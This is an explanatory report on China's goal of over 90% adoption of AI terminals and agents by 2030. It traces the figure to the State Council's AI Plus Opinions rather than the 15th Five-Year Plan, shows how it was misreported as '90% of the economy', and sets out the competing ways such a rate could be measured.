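# China's goal of 90% AI adoption by 2030: where it comes from and how it would be measured

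## What are the 15th Five-Year Plan and the AI Plus initiative?

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the Chinese government's programme for economic and social development from 2026 to 2030. The AI Plus initiative is its policy of spreading artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy, public services and government. They are set out in separate documents, which went through different procedures and have different legal standing. The State Council, China's cabinet, set the 90% target for "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications in an AI Plus document of August 2025. Some news reports in March 2026 treated the plan and the initiative as one and wrongly credited the plan with a goal of putting AI into 90% of the economy.

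### How a five-year plan comes about

China adopted five-year planning from the Soviet Union and carried out 14 plans between 1953 and the start of the present one, according to *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The plans loosened in the 2000s, when detailed growth targets began to matter less than broad statements of priority (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026). In 2003 the planning commission, modelled on the Soviet agency Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). Three years later the authorities changed the Chinese term for the five-year plan from *jihua* to *guihua*. Both words translate as "plan" in English, but *guihua* has a broader sense of strategic guidance.

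The Communist Party takes the first step in making a five-year plan. In January 2025 its Politburo set up a drafting group under Xi Jinping, which began work on 11 February. Xi reported in *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议》的说明*, his explanation of the draft to the Party's Central Committee, that six teams toured 12 provinces and that an online consultation drew more than three million comments, which officials condensed into some 1,500 suggestions. The Central Committee adopted the final text, known as the Recommendations, at its meeting of 20–23 October 2025. Hangzhou Normal University's higher-education bulletin, *高教动态* (2025), reprints the meeting's communiqué.

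The government then expands the Recommendations into a much longer text, the Outline. Despite its name, the Outline is the full plan, with 62 chapters in 18 parts. The NDRC drafts it with other ministries and sends it to the Party leadership and the State Council. It then goes to the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, for approval. The NPC approved the current Outline on 12 March 2026, as China Daily (2026) reported.

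On the same day, the NPC adopted a National Development Planning Law, which writes this sequence into statute for the first time. Li (2026), in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the bill, says the law should help the Party's positions become the will of the state through legal procedure. Later changes follow the same order. Under Article 21, reproduced in Wei (2026), *Law on National Development Plans*, the State Council may propose an adjustment, the Party's Central Committee must agree to it, and the NPC's Standing Committee then reviews and approves it, so a ministry cannot revise a number in the Outline on its own.

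### From the Outline to ministries and provinces

The Outline guides other national and local plans. Ministries write national plans for particular themes, such as an industry or a technology, and Article 24 requires them to base these on the Outline. Each province writes its own five-year outline. It must submit the draft to the NDRC for alignment with the national plan, get approval from its people's congress and then file the final version with the NDRC. Cities and counties align their plans with those of the level above. Each year, the State Council breaks the Outline's main indicators down into targets for that year.

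Unlike a five-year plan, a State Council "opinion" is a policy directive from the cabinet to the rest of the administration, and the legislature does not vote on it. The State Council (2025) addressed the AI Plus Opinions to all provincial governments and central ministries, which are supposed to turn them into their own measures. An opinion can therefore be issued faster than a plan, and it can include a numerical target that the legislature has not examined.

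The difference also affects who checks the results. Under the planning law, a mid-term evaluation of the Outline goes to the NPC's Standing Committee and a final evaluation goes to the full NPC. Article 34 makes progress on the Outline an important reference in judging how regions and departments do their jobs. These provisions do not extend to every number in a State Council opinion, though the State Council can order its own review.

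Lower governments have traditionally had a fair amount of discretion in planning. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes each new plan as setting off a wave of provincial and local plans that adapt central guidance to local priorities and make it concrete. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) interprets the new law as an attempt to take back that discretion, partly to stop vanity projects and hidden local borrowing. The drafting history only partly supports this interpretation. The duty to submit provincial drafts to the NDRC appears in none of the three earlier versions that Wei compares and was added at the last stage. However, a sentence telling local governments to suit their plans to local conditions and bring out local features was also added at that stage.

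### Binding and anticipatory indicators

The Outline sets numerical targets for only some of its many aims. Box 1 of EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists 20 indicators, of which eight are binding and twelve are anticipatory.

Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide that China emits per unit of GDP, is a binding indicator and is to fall by 17% over the five years. An anticipatory indicator is the value added of the core industries of the digital economy, which is to rise from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This statistical category covers suppliers of digital products, services and infrastructure, so it includes a company that sells AI software but not a steel mill that uses it.

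The two labels differ in who has to answer for the result. Xu Shaoshi, then head of the NDRC, explained in 2016 that agencies and regional governments have a duty to complete binding tasks and that their officials face a re-evaluation if they fall short, as Wang (2016), in *2 targets encourage green development*, reported. For anticipatory indicators the state relies mainly on companies and consumers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Backgrounder* on an earlier plan calls them "soft targets", for market forces to meet with government support. Chapter 62 of the current Outline keeps the distinction. The government will divide binding tasks up and assign responsibility for them, whereas for industrial development it promises a favourable policy, institutional and legal environment. (Translators also render "anticipatory" as "expected", "guiding" or "indicative".)

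The rule about annual targets covers the Outline's main indicators and does not exempt the anticipatory ones, so officials still have to deal with these every year. GDP growth is itself anticipatory, and this plan gives it no five-year number, only a commitment to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and to set a target each year. Some foreign organisations complained that this was vague, according to People's Daily's *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景①* (2026), which quoted a government economist's reply that the Outline has enough measurable anchors elsewhere.

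### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The "plus" formula dates from 2015, when the government launched Internet Plus, a policy of bringing offline business online. AI was then only the 11th item under that policy, as the newsletter Geopolitechs points out. It gives food delivery and ride-hailing as examples of the older policy, in which the internet matched customers with meals and cars but didn't change the meals or cars. AI Plus is supposed to go further and change how people work, by adding the ability to apply and create knowledge. This makes its adoption harder to observe from outside. Anyone can see whether a restaurant takes orders online, but it takes an inspection or a survey to find out whether a factory's scheduling depends on a trained model.

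Under the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025), AI was still mostly one part of a digital infrastructure programme. In *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, Kong and Li (2026) write that the plan laid foundations such as computing hubs, data centres and 5G networks, and that AI was used mainly in manufacturing and in upgrading services. They trace AI Plus to the 2024 government work report, the premier's annual statement to the NPC.

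The State Council set out the details of the policy on 26 August 2025, when it released the AI Plus Opinions (Document No. 11 of 2025). The Opinions call for AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with six fields by 2027, with the adoption rate for terminals and agents above 70%. By 2030 that rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", terms that the State Council leaves broad.

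The Party's Recommendations followed two months later and put AI at the centre of the coming plan. The Outline of March 2026 then incorporated AI Plus, which was already in force. Chapter 13 contains a commitment to implement it fully, and Box 10 is a programme for doing so. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted more than 50 mentions of AI in the Outline, well above the number in its predecessor. The count is fair evidence that AI is a priority, but not of a duty to reach a particular level of use, because most of the passages include no number.

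### The six fields

The Opinions and Box 10 of the Outline share the same six headings, with some differences in what stands beneath them.

| Field | Examples in the AI Plus Opinions (2025) | Examples in Box 10 of the Outline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI-driven research methods, large scientific models, open datasets; also philosophy and social science | Scientific models and research platforms; joint work with quantum technology, life sciences and 6G |
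| Industry | AI in design, pilot testing, production and operation; farm machinery; services such as finance, law and transport | Control of power systems, energy exploration, crop breeding; terminals and agents in service industries |
| Consumption | Intelligent assistants, connected cars, AI phones and computers, smart home devices, wearables | AI phones, computers and robots; "experience centers" where people can try AI products |
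| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly | Tutoring and AI-assisted teachers; diagnosis in primary-level clinics; robots for dangerous jobs or those short of workers |
| Governance | City infrastructure, government services, public safety, environmental monitoring | Market supervision, workplace safety, disaster relief, public security, oversight of the internet |
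| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, support for the United Nations' role | A World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization; a platform under the Belt and Road Initiative |

Manufacturing and finance come under industry, healthcare and education come under people's livelihoods, and city management comes under governance. The headings vary slightly even within the Outline. The opening of Chapter 13 lists five areas, which include culture as a separate area but leave out consumption and global cooperation. In the Opinions, culture is a topic within people's livelihoods.

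### Terms and institutions

In Chinese policy language, a "terminal" is the device at the user's end of a network, and an intelligent terminal is one with built-in AI functions. The State Council's examples are connected vehicles, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. For example, while a simple chatbot can suggest trains for a journey, an agent can compare them, book the seats and put the trip in the calendar.

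A penetration rate is the share of a population, such as people, firms, devices or whole industries, that uses a technology. If 300 of a province's 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, the penetration rate among those hospitals is 30%, regardless of how many scans the AI reads. The Chinese word is *pujilü*, which English versions of the Opinions translate as either "penetration rate" or "adoption rate", with no difference in meaning.

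Many Chinese industrial figures cover only above-scale enterprises, meaning firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (a little under 3 million US dollars) from their main business. A rate among these enterprises covers most of industry by output but leaves out a great many smaller firms, including small workshops.

Three central bodies matter for counting and promoting AI use. The NDRC drafts the Outline and checks the plans of ministries and provinces against it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) compiles official statistics, including GDP and the surveys of above-scale enterprises.

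## Where does the 90% figure come from, and is it in the plan?

The 90% figure comes from one sentence in the AI Plus Opinions. The Outline supports the AI Plus initiative, but neither its list of main indicators nor its AI chapters contain a 90% rate. The words "of the economy" come from commentary outside the government.

### One sentence in the AI Plus Opinions

The State Council (2025) set out the initiative's whole timetable in one paragraph. The goals for 2035 have no numbers, and most of those for 2027 are equally vague, such as rapid growth in the core industries of the intelligent economy and a much larger role for AI in public governance. The two adoption rates, over 70% for 2027 and over 90% for 2030, are the only goals in the paragraph that could be checked against a statistic, which probably explains why they attracted so much attention. However, the paragraph doesn't define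 the rate or give a starting value for 2025.

In Chinese, the 2030 goal is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90%. Word by word, that is "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents, *deng*, application, adoption rate, over 90%". The 2027 goal has the same wording, but with 70%. Neither goal contains the Chinese word for "economy", which appears in the next clause of the 2030 sentence, where the State Council looks forward to the intelligent economy becoming a major source of growth.

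*Deng* is a word that Chinese writers put after a list. It often means "and others", in which case the rate would also cover AI products that the State Council did not name. But it can also close a complete list. Just above the timetable, for example, the State Council named six fields of AI Plus, added *deng*, and in the next paragraph referred to the "6" key fields. So the grammar doesn't show whether, say, an AI translation program on an ordinary computer falls under the target. Even if *deng* means "and others" here, a list that starts with devices and agents most naturally continues with other products that people use. It would be a stretch to include steelmaking or farming as such.

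The word after *deng*, *yingyong*, is also ambiguous. It can mean "applications" (products) or "application" (use). If the State Council meant use, a phone whose owner never uses its AI functions might not count.

English translators have treated these words differently. The newsletter Sinocism chose "applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and intelligent agents", which keeps both words and treats the list as open. The September 2025 translation of the State Council document by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, leaves out both *deng* and *yingyong*, so in that version the rate covers only terminals and agents. It also translates *pujilü* as "penetration rate" for 2027 but "adoption rate" for 2030. Someone reading only the English could easily conclude that officials meant to measure two different things.

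The narrow list also appears in China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), a summary that the Chinese government's English website carried the day after the release. This is weak evidence that *deng* adds little to the list, because a newspaper summary may not reflect what the drafters intended.

| Version | What the rate covers | Term used for 2027 | Term used for 2030 |
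|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text of the Opinions | Terminals, agents, *deng*, with *yingyong* ("application") | *pujilü* | *pujilü* |
| Sinocism's translation | Applications such as terminals and agents | Penetration rate | Penetration rate |
| CSET's translation | Terminals and agents | Penetration rate | Adoption rate |
| China Daily | Terminals and agents | Penetration rate | Penetration rate |

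In all of these versions, officials would count something other than the economy. Other passages of the Opinions support this reading, because they treat terminals and agents as particular products. The passage on consumption describes them as goods for companies to develop, and the passage on industry describes them as tools that should spread through services such as software, finance, law, transport and trade. The State Council also treats agents as a new way of working, for jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

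The State Council's Opinions discuss using AI in factory and farm production but set no adoption target for either. A reader who takes "90% of the economy" literally will think of these sectors first.

### The Outline's main indicators

A headline goal of the Five-Year Plan would normally appear in Box 1 of the Outline, which lists 20 main indicators. None of them is about AI. Three cover economic development, three innovation, seven people's wellbeing, five the environment, and two food and energy security. The list is the same in EUCLERA's English translation of the final text and in the Chinese draft hosted by NPC Observer (2026), a website about China's legislature.

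The three innovation indicators are growth in research and development spending, the number of high-value patents per 10,000 people, and the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy. The last is the closest to AI of all the indicators in Box 1. The plan is to raise that share by two percentage points, to 12.5%. With China's GDP now above 140 trillion yuan, two percentage points equals about 2.8 trillion yuan a year.

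This is a large goal, but it covers what the digital industries produce. If a Chinese phone maker sells more handsets abroad, the share can rise even if nobody in China uses more AI. Wider use of AI in a hospital adds to the share only through what the hospital's suppliers sell. The share could therefore reach 12.5% while AI use is still patchy, or fall short even if AI is widely used. All three innovation indicators are also anticipatory.

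The draft prepared for the legislature's session has the same 20 indicators in Box 1 as the final text, with the same targets and labels, though other parts of the text changed. For example, the final version adds the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft) to a list of new fields that need legislation. So if officials ever considered an AI rate for Box 1, they dropped it before the draft reached the deputies.

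The drafters may have had a practical reason for leaving the adoption rate out of Box 1. Almost every line there has a recent value next to the target, and footnotes explain how to read some of the figures. One, for instance, defines grain production capacity as the output that farmers can reliably achieve. An adoption rate with no starting value or definition would have looked out of place. This is only an inference, since the drafters gave no explanation.

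### The AI chapters and the rest of the text

The main AI passages are in Part Four of the Outline, on "Digital China". Chapter 12 covers computing power, algorithms and data, chapter 13 putting AI to use, and chapter 14 regulation and international cooperation. These three chapters and Box 10, the programme for AI Plus, contain no numerical goals.

Box 10 covers the same products as the 90% target, including terminals and agents in service industries and AI phones and robots for consumers. The planners evidently considered these products but left out the 90% rate.

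The plan does include targets for digital equipment. Box 7, on infrastructure, lists 500,000 base stations for 5G-Advanced, an upgraded form of 5G, and one million ports for a fast type of fibre-optic connection. Like the share of the core digital industries, these figures measure supply. A telecoms company can install a base station and report it as complete before anyone has used it for AI.

The Chinese text of the Outline sets several targets for rates of use in its ordinary paragraphs, outside Box 1. Machines should do more than 80% of ploughing, sowing and harvesting, and enrolment should reach 95% in preschool education and 65% in higher education. The farm machinery target is the closest parallel to an AI adoption rate, because it also measures how far a technology has spread among its possible uses. The planners could have repeated the 90% goal in chapter 13 in the same way, without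 making it a main indicator.

Neither 70% nor 90% appears as a rate for AI in the running text of the plan's 62 chapters or in Boxes 1 to 10. The running text uses the figure 90% only once, in chapter 1, for the share of surface water that meets a quality standard. The later boxes cover subjects such as trade, farming, population and the environment, so they are unlikely to contain a national AI target.

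The opening of chapter 13 ends with a broad promise, with no number attached, to "empower all sectors of the economy and society" (EUCLERA's translation). The Chinese uses a set phrase, 千行百业, literally "a thousand trades and a hundred industries", which means every line of business. English readers who already have the 90% figure in mind might combine it with this promise and think the plan has such a target.

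### How the rate became "90% of the economy"

English-language commentators began applying the 90% figure to the economy instead of devices. In September 2025, the month after the State Council released the Opinions, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published a piece arguing that the goal would fail, under a headline about China putting AI into 90% of its economy. On 5 March 2026, a week before the legislature approved the Outline, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the figure and correctly attributed it to AI Plus, not to the text of the plan. Shorter summaries then presented 90% as a goal of the Five-Year Plan itself.

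The wording of the Opinions makes it easy to mistake the adoption rate for a share of the economy. In the sentence on 2027, the goal of integrating AI with six broad fields comes directly before the adoption rate. The Chinese text lists these as separate items, and Sinocism's translation separates them with a semicolon. China Daily instead joined them, describing deep integration in six sectors "with the penetration rate" of terminals and agents expected to pass 70%. This makes the rate look like a measure of the integration, so a reader could conclude that AI will be integrated into 70% of the six sectors by 2027 and into 90% of the economy by 2030. The wording alone doesn't show whether writers at Carnegie or elsewhere made the mistake this way.

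The State Council's 90% target applies to a much narrower aim than general AI adoption. The Opinions open with the aim of integrating AI with all industries and fields of the economy and society, but they attach no percentage to it. The phrase "90% AI adoption" is still a partly fair description of the government's ambition, since 90% is modest compared with all industries and fields.

The summaries are therefore wrong about which document contains the figure, and the headline is wrong about what it measures. The first error is fairly harmless, since both documents come from the same government and the plan supports the policy, but the second changes what the target means. A country where nearly everyone had an AI phone and used an agent to book trains might well meet the target as the State Council worded it, even if most of its factories ran without AI. The wording doesn't specify what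 the 90% is a percentage of, so much depends on how officials interpret it.

With only a few more words, a report in March 2026 could have accurately said that the State Council wants adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 90% by 2030, and that the new Five-Year Plan calls for fully implementing the policy behind this goal.

### How much authority the figure has

The 90% rate is a policy goal that the State Council, China's cabinet, addressed to every province and ministry, so it carries much more weight than a forecast or a slogan. It carries less weight than an indicator in the Five-Year Plan, because it isn't labeled binding or anticipatory and the State Council could lower or redefine it in another document without the approvals needed to change the Plan's Outline.

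The safest reading is that the Outline endorses AI Plus but not specifically the 90% goal. Chapter 13 calls for AI Plus to be "fully" implemented, and the initiative's founding document contains the 90% goal, so one could argue that the Outline indirectly supports the figure. This argument is weakened by the planners' own version of the programme in Box 10, which keeps the terminals and agents but leaves out the number.

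The endorsement still has practical effects. Under chapter 62, central government money goes first to the major tasks, policies and projects in the plan, and financial policy should support the plan's priority fields. The government will also check whether its other policies are consistent with the plan. An official who wants funds for AI in clinics or factories can therefore cite the Outline, although it doesn't set a level of use that they have to reach.

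Chapter 62 also suggests how hard the government would push for the rate if it were in the plan. The chapter groups industrial development with the anticipatory indicators and public services with the binding ones. AI Plus includes both, since it covers phones and industrial software as well as diagnosis in public clinics. A single adoption rate for terminals and agents looks more like an anticipatory goal, because it depends largely on what companies sell and what people choose to buy. The innovation indicators in Box 1 are all anticipatory, so an AI rate probably would have been too.

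The figure has started to appear in formal plans below the national level. For example, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI development plan of Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, sets a goal of more than 90% adoption by 2030 for new-generation AI terminals, agents and similar applications. The city government issued it on 31 July 2026. Its wording is almost the same as the State Council's, including *deng*, but it replaces "intelligent terminals" with "artificial intelligence terminals". This could exclude devices that companies sell as "smart" but that contain little AI, although the change may be only stylistic.

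The State Council asked only for rapid growth in the core industries of the intelligent economy, but Chongqing added its own target for those industries of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. The city kept the national 90% adoption goal unchanged and put it in a plan that the city government has told its districts, counties and departments to carry out. For Chongqing's officials, the goal therefore has a more direct place in the planning system than it has in the national Outline.

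## What would 90% be a percentage of?

The State Council set the 90% target without saying what it is a percentage of, and no ministry appears to have published a definition since. The wording allows at least six readings: 90% of people, devices, firms, output, industries or activities within firms. With the same amount of AI use, China could be close to the target on one reading and far from it on another.

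### What the Opinions leave out

To work out a penetration rate, a statistician needs a population to count, such as all adults or all factories. They also need a definition of use, a threshold for how much use is enough, and a source of data. For AI phones, the population could be everyone in China, everyone with a phone, or the phones themselves. "Use" could mean owning an AI phone or trying its AI functions, and the threshold could be once ever or once a week. The data could come from manufacturers' sales, app records or a survey, and these would probably give different rates.

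The State Council (2025) listed some intelligent terminals, from connected cars to wearables, which helps a little to define the term. It gave no population, threshold or data source for the 90% goal. The Opinions call for other kinds of assessment, such as tests of what AI models can do, but not for a survey of who uses the models.

Foreign analysts quickly noticed the gap. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, pointed out the lack of guidance on how to measure AI penetration. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, found it unclear whether the rates covered only the six key fields or the whole economy. He asked several people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, and got different answers. Most added that the text wasn't clear.

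Explanations for readers in China don't make the denominator clear either. In December 2025, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2025) named connected cars, AI phones and smart homes as examples of terminals, but didn't say what the target was a percentage of. It also introduced the 70% rate with the words "on an optimistic estimate", as if it were a forecast.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that such targets are "more gestural than actual". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, similarly calls the figures aspirational and treats them as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort. Officials and firms can follow such a signal without knowing what the 90% is a percentage of, which may be why nobody has defined it.

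Sheehan also thinks the rate would be impossible to measure even if the State Council had worded it clearly. This is an overstatement, because the government has defined similar rates for 5G that officials can calculate. His view that the targets are "borderline impossible" is also hard to assess without knowing what officials would count. If owning any phone with an AI function were enough, 90% might not be especially ambitious.

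### People, devices or firms?

Some readers interpret the rate as a share of people. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* explained the 2027 goal to mean that AI assistants and devices would become daily necessities for over 70% of people in China, much as mobile payments did in the 2010s. Some press coverage converted that percentage to 980 million people, based on a population of 1.4 billion.

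The Opinions give this reading some support. The State Council wants "all people" to share in the benefits of AI, and the sentence with the 90% rate ends with a call for inclusive technology. But that sentence doesn't mention people or the population, and elsewhere the State Council calls for terminals and agents to spread through industries such as finance, law and transport. A bank's agent for checking loan applications might count toward the rate even though it doesn't belong to any one person.

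Even if the rate is about people, it doesn't imply 980 million users, because officials could count only adults or only internet users. If they counted the whole population, the 2030 target would be 1.26 billion people. That would have to include some children under 15, who make up well over a tenth of the population.

A share of people would at least be practical to measure. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which reports on internet use, already counts users of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to CIW's *China's gen-AI user base doubled in 6 months*, CNNIC surveys 30,000 people in 31 provinces by telephone and counts those who have actively used such a product in a given period. However, generative AI differs from terminals and agents. A person can use a chatbot on an old computer without having an intelligent terminal, or own a connected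 car, which may be an intelligent terminal, without ever using generative AI.

The most literal reading is a share of devices, since the State Council named devices. Officials would then have to choose between counting devices sold and devices in use. Suppose a town has 1,000 phones in use, 200 of them bought this year. If 180 of the new phones are AI phones and none of the old ones are, AI phones make up 90% of sales but only 18% of phones in use.

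Reading the 90% as a share of devices with AI makes sense for phones, which can come with or without it, but not for AI agents, which always have it. Adoption of agents has to be measured as the share of people, firms or tasks that use one. A single rate covering both terminals and agents would need a population that can use both, and the obvious candidates are people and firms.

In *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) describes the 2027 goal as more than 70% adoption of AI applications in the six priority areas of AI Plus. Lin doesn't specify what to count within each area. The areas can't be the population, because 90% of six is not a whole number. Officials could count firms in industry, clinics in healthcare and offices in government, but they would then need a rule for combining the results. Global cooperation,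 one of the six areas, also has no obvious population to count.

### One economy, several rates

An invented example shows how much the choice of population matters. An economy has 100 firms in 10 industries, with one large firm and nine small ones in each industry. Each large firm makes 6% of total output and each small one about 0.44%, so the 10 large firms together make 60% and the 90 small ones 40%.

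In each of nine industries, the large firm and two of the small ones use some AI. No firm in the tenth industry uses any. That makes 27 users, nine large and 18 small, which together produce 62% of output (9 × 6% + 18 × 0.44%).

Now suppose that most of these firms use AI only for peripheral tasks, such as drafting emails, and that only four large firms and two small ones use it in a core process, such as running a production line.

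| What officials count | Share with any AI use | Share with AI in a core process |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 27% | 6% |
| Large firms only | 90% | 40% |
| Output of the firms that use AI | 62% | About 25% |
| Industries with at least one firm that uses AI | 90% | 40–60%, depending on where the two small firms are |

A minister in this economy could truthfully announce that 90% of industries had adopted AI, even though 73 of the 100 firms had never used it. A critic looking at the same firms on the same day could truthfully put adoption at 6%.

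The result for industries also depends on how much of an industry must use AI for it to count, which a headline would probably leave out. The table counts an industry if at least one of its firms uses AI. If at least half of its firms had to use AI, the rate would fall from 90% to zero, because no industry has more than three users among its ten firms. If the firms using AI had to produce at least half of the industry's output, the rate would be 90% again, because the large firm alone makes 60% of its industry's output.

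The share of output is also easy to misread, because the 62% covers everything the 27 firms produce, including goods made without AI. If a large carmaker's legal department starts using a chatbot, all the cars the company makes count toward the share.

Counting activities instead of firms would avoid this problem but give a much lower figure. Suppose each of the 100 firms has ten activities, from design to customer service, and the 27 firms that use AI each use it in only one. AI is then used in 27 of 1,000 activities, or 2.7%. This measure is probably the closest to what people imagine when they hear that AI is "integrated" into an economy, but it also takes the most work to collect, since somebody has to check each activity in every firm.

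### How the 5G plan defined its rates

Chinese officials have defined similar rates in the annex to the government's 5G plan, which sets eight numerical targets and explains in notes what each one counts. Two of the targets are close parallels to the AI rate, one for people and one for industrial firms.

| | 5G among people | 5G in industry | AI Plus rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 45% | Over 70% in 2027, over 90% in 2030 |
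| Population | Everyone in China | Large and medium industrial firms | Not stated |
| What counts as use | Having a phone account that uses the 5G network | Using 5G in production, operations or similar activities | Not stated |
| Threshold | Active at the end of the reporting period | Any such use | Not stated |
| Data source | Phone companies' billing systems | Not stated | Not stated |

Officials calculate the industrial rate as the percentage of large and medium industrial firms that use 5G. A statistical rule from 2017 determines which firms are large or medium, so a ministry can't quietly change the size categories to improve the result. The other targets include 5G's share of mobile internet traffic (75%) and the number of base stations per 10,000 people (38).

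The definitions have weaknesses. The industrial rate leaves out small firms, and a factory with one 5G camera appears to count as much as one that runs every machine over 5G. The rate for people uses billing records, so a person with two 5G numbers probably counts twice. For a target of 2,000 model 5G users, such as factories, mines and hospitals, the officials left the detailed criteria to a later guide. Still, readers can see these weaknesses and allow for them, which they can't do with the AI rate.

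If officials applied the industrial formula to AI, they would get 90% in the invented economy above, because nine of its ten large firms use some AI. The formula is reasonable for 5G in heavy industry, but it would miss most businesses if it were used to measure AI across an economy.

AI use is also harder to count than 5G use. A 5G connection goes through a phone company, which records it for billing. An AI model can run on a phone or a firm's own computers without any outside company knowing. For many uses, officials would have to rely on surveys or firms' own reports.

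The annex uses *pujilü*, the same word as in the AI Plus Opinions, for people, and *shentoulü* (roughly "permeation rate") for firms. If the Opinions follow the same usage, the 90% refers to a share of people. This is weak evidence, because one annex doesn't establish a general rule. According to Sheehan, the NDRC wrote the Opinions, and its planners may be less particular about these words than telecoms officials are. But together with the fact that agents don't fit the device reading, the wording makes a share of people slightly more likely than the alternatives.

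### A standard for AI devices

A new set of national standards could help to decide which devices count. In 2026 MIIT, the commerce ministry, the market regulator and other departments launched GB/Z 177, a series that grades how intelligent an AI terminal is. (The letters "GB/Z" mark a national guidance document, which companies don't have to follow.)

Two research and testing institutes, one of them part of MIIT, explained the series in 中国电子报 (2026). They wrote that companies had been selling "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" since 2023 without agreeing on what the label meant, and that some products didn't do what their advertising promised.

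Under the standard, an AI terminal is a device that can actively perceive and understand its surroundings, interact in several ways (such as by voice and image), provide intelligent services and learn, in order to complete particular tasks. The series has four levels:

- L1, "response"
- L2, "tool"
- L3, "assistance"
- L4, "collaboration"

Testers place a device on this scale by checking its perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning in realistic situations. They look at what the device can do by itself and what it can do with help from remote computers. So far the standard gives requirements only for L1 to L3 and leaves L4 for a later revision.

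To use the series for the 90% target, a ministry would have to choose a minimum level, and that choice would greatly affect the measured adoption rate, even if nobody changed how they use AI. The scale begins with carrying out basic commands, so a rule of "L1 or above" might count a speaker that plays songs on request. A rule of "L3 or above" would probably exclude many products that shops now sell as AI devices.

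The first batch of the series also covers only some of the State Council's examples. It has standards for seven types of product: mobile devices, small computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. It has none for robots or most home appliances, and the standard for cars grades the cockpit, not the driving. More product types may follow. Agents are a bigger gap, because the series grades devices and the Opinions list agents separately.

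Even a complete series would settle only part of the definition. Statisticians could use it to decide whether a phone is intelligent enough to count, but it wouldn't establish whether to divide by the number of phones or people, or whether the owner ever uses the AI functions. The institutes don't mention the adoption rate in their explanation, but they suggest that local governments could pay larger trade-in subsidies for higher-level devices. If that happens, officials will need to record the level of each subsidised device, and those records could become a useful source of sales data.

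### What local governments count

Some provinces have set goals for AI terminals that avoid the problem. Zhejiang wants its above-scale enterprises in the AI terminal industry to have revenue of more than 500 billion yuan in 2027, 中国电子报 (2026) reported in February. Shandong is aiming for about 400 billion yuan in 2026. A revenue goal doesn't require defining a population, and firms already report their revenue. But like the Outline's indicator for the core digital industries, these goals track what companies supply and don't show how either province would measure use.

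Zhejiang's plan uses the word "terminal" broadly. It covers phones, computers, wearables and smart home devices, as well as industrial and medical equipment, drones and unmanned boats. A category of future terminals includes humanoid robots and flying cars. If the national rate covered all of these, it would make less sense as a share of people, because few people will own equipment such as unmanned boats.

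Chongqing has adopted the percentage in three documents without defining it in any of them. Its December 2025 action plan sets a faster schedule than the national one, with targets of more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027. The plan includes the ambiguous word *yingyong* ("application") in the 2027 goal but not in the 2026 one, so its drafters evidently didn't think the word changed what they were measuring.

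The longer plan for 2026–2030 first appeared as a draft for public comment. In it, the Chongqing city government (重庆市人民政府) listed 16 indicators, with columns for the 2025 situation and the 2030 target. The adoption rate has a target of 90% but only a dash for 2025, and the draft gives no formula for calculating it.

The draft leaves the AI rate blank, but it does give a *pujilü* for 5G users, of over 84%. It also reports that factories in Chongqing made 10.6 million AI computers, or 19.4% of the total. A device-based AI rate could start from that figure, but it covers computers made in the city, not those used there.

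In the final plan of July 2026, the Chongqing municipal government cut the list to 13 indicators. It kept the adoption rate, which it labelled anticipatory, again with a dash in place of a 2025 figure. In two notes below the table, the government explains that square brackets mark cumulative figures and that the indicators are for guidance and don't limit how many companies may enter a market, but it doesn't explain the rate.

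Some of the 2025 figures changed considerably between the draft and the final version:

| Indicator | 2025 figure in the draft | 2025 figure in the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 89 | 392 |
| High-quality datasets | 340 | 85 |
| Combined "AI Plus" application scenarios | 100 | 30 |

The city didn't explain these changes. New data could account for some of them, but officials probably also changed what they counted as an AI company or a high-quality dataset. Companies and datasets are fairly concrete, yet the number of AI companies reported for a past year more than quadrupled between two versions of a plan. A percentage with no definition could change at least as much.

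Chongqing seems to be waiting for the central government to provide a method. In the draft plan, the city intended to link up with national statistics on the intelligent economy and to "explore" ways of collecting data on each district's progress. In the final plan, it promises to set up statistics and monitor key AI indicators in line with national arrangements. This suggests that, 11 months after the State Council announced the rate, Chongqing still had no national method to apply. Its own first deadline, for 70%, is the end of 2026. The city could announce that it has met the goal, but without a figure for 2025 or a definition, nobody outside the government could tell how much had changed.

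## What do China's official adoption figures show?

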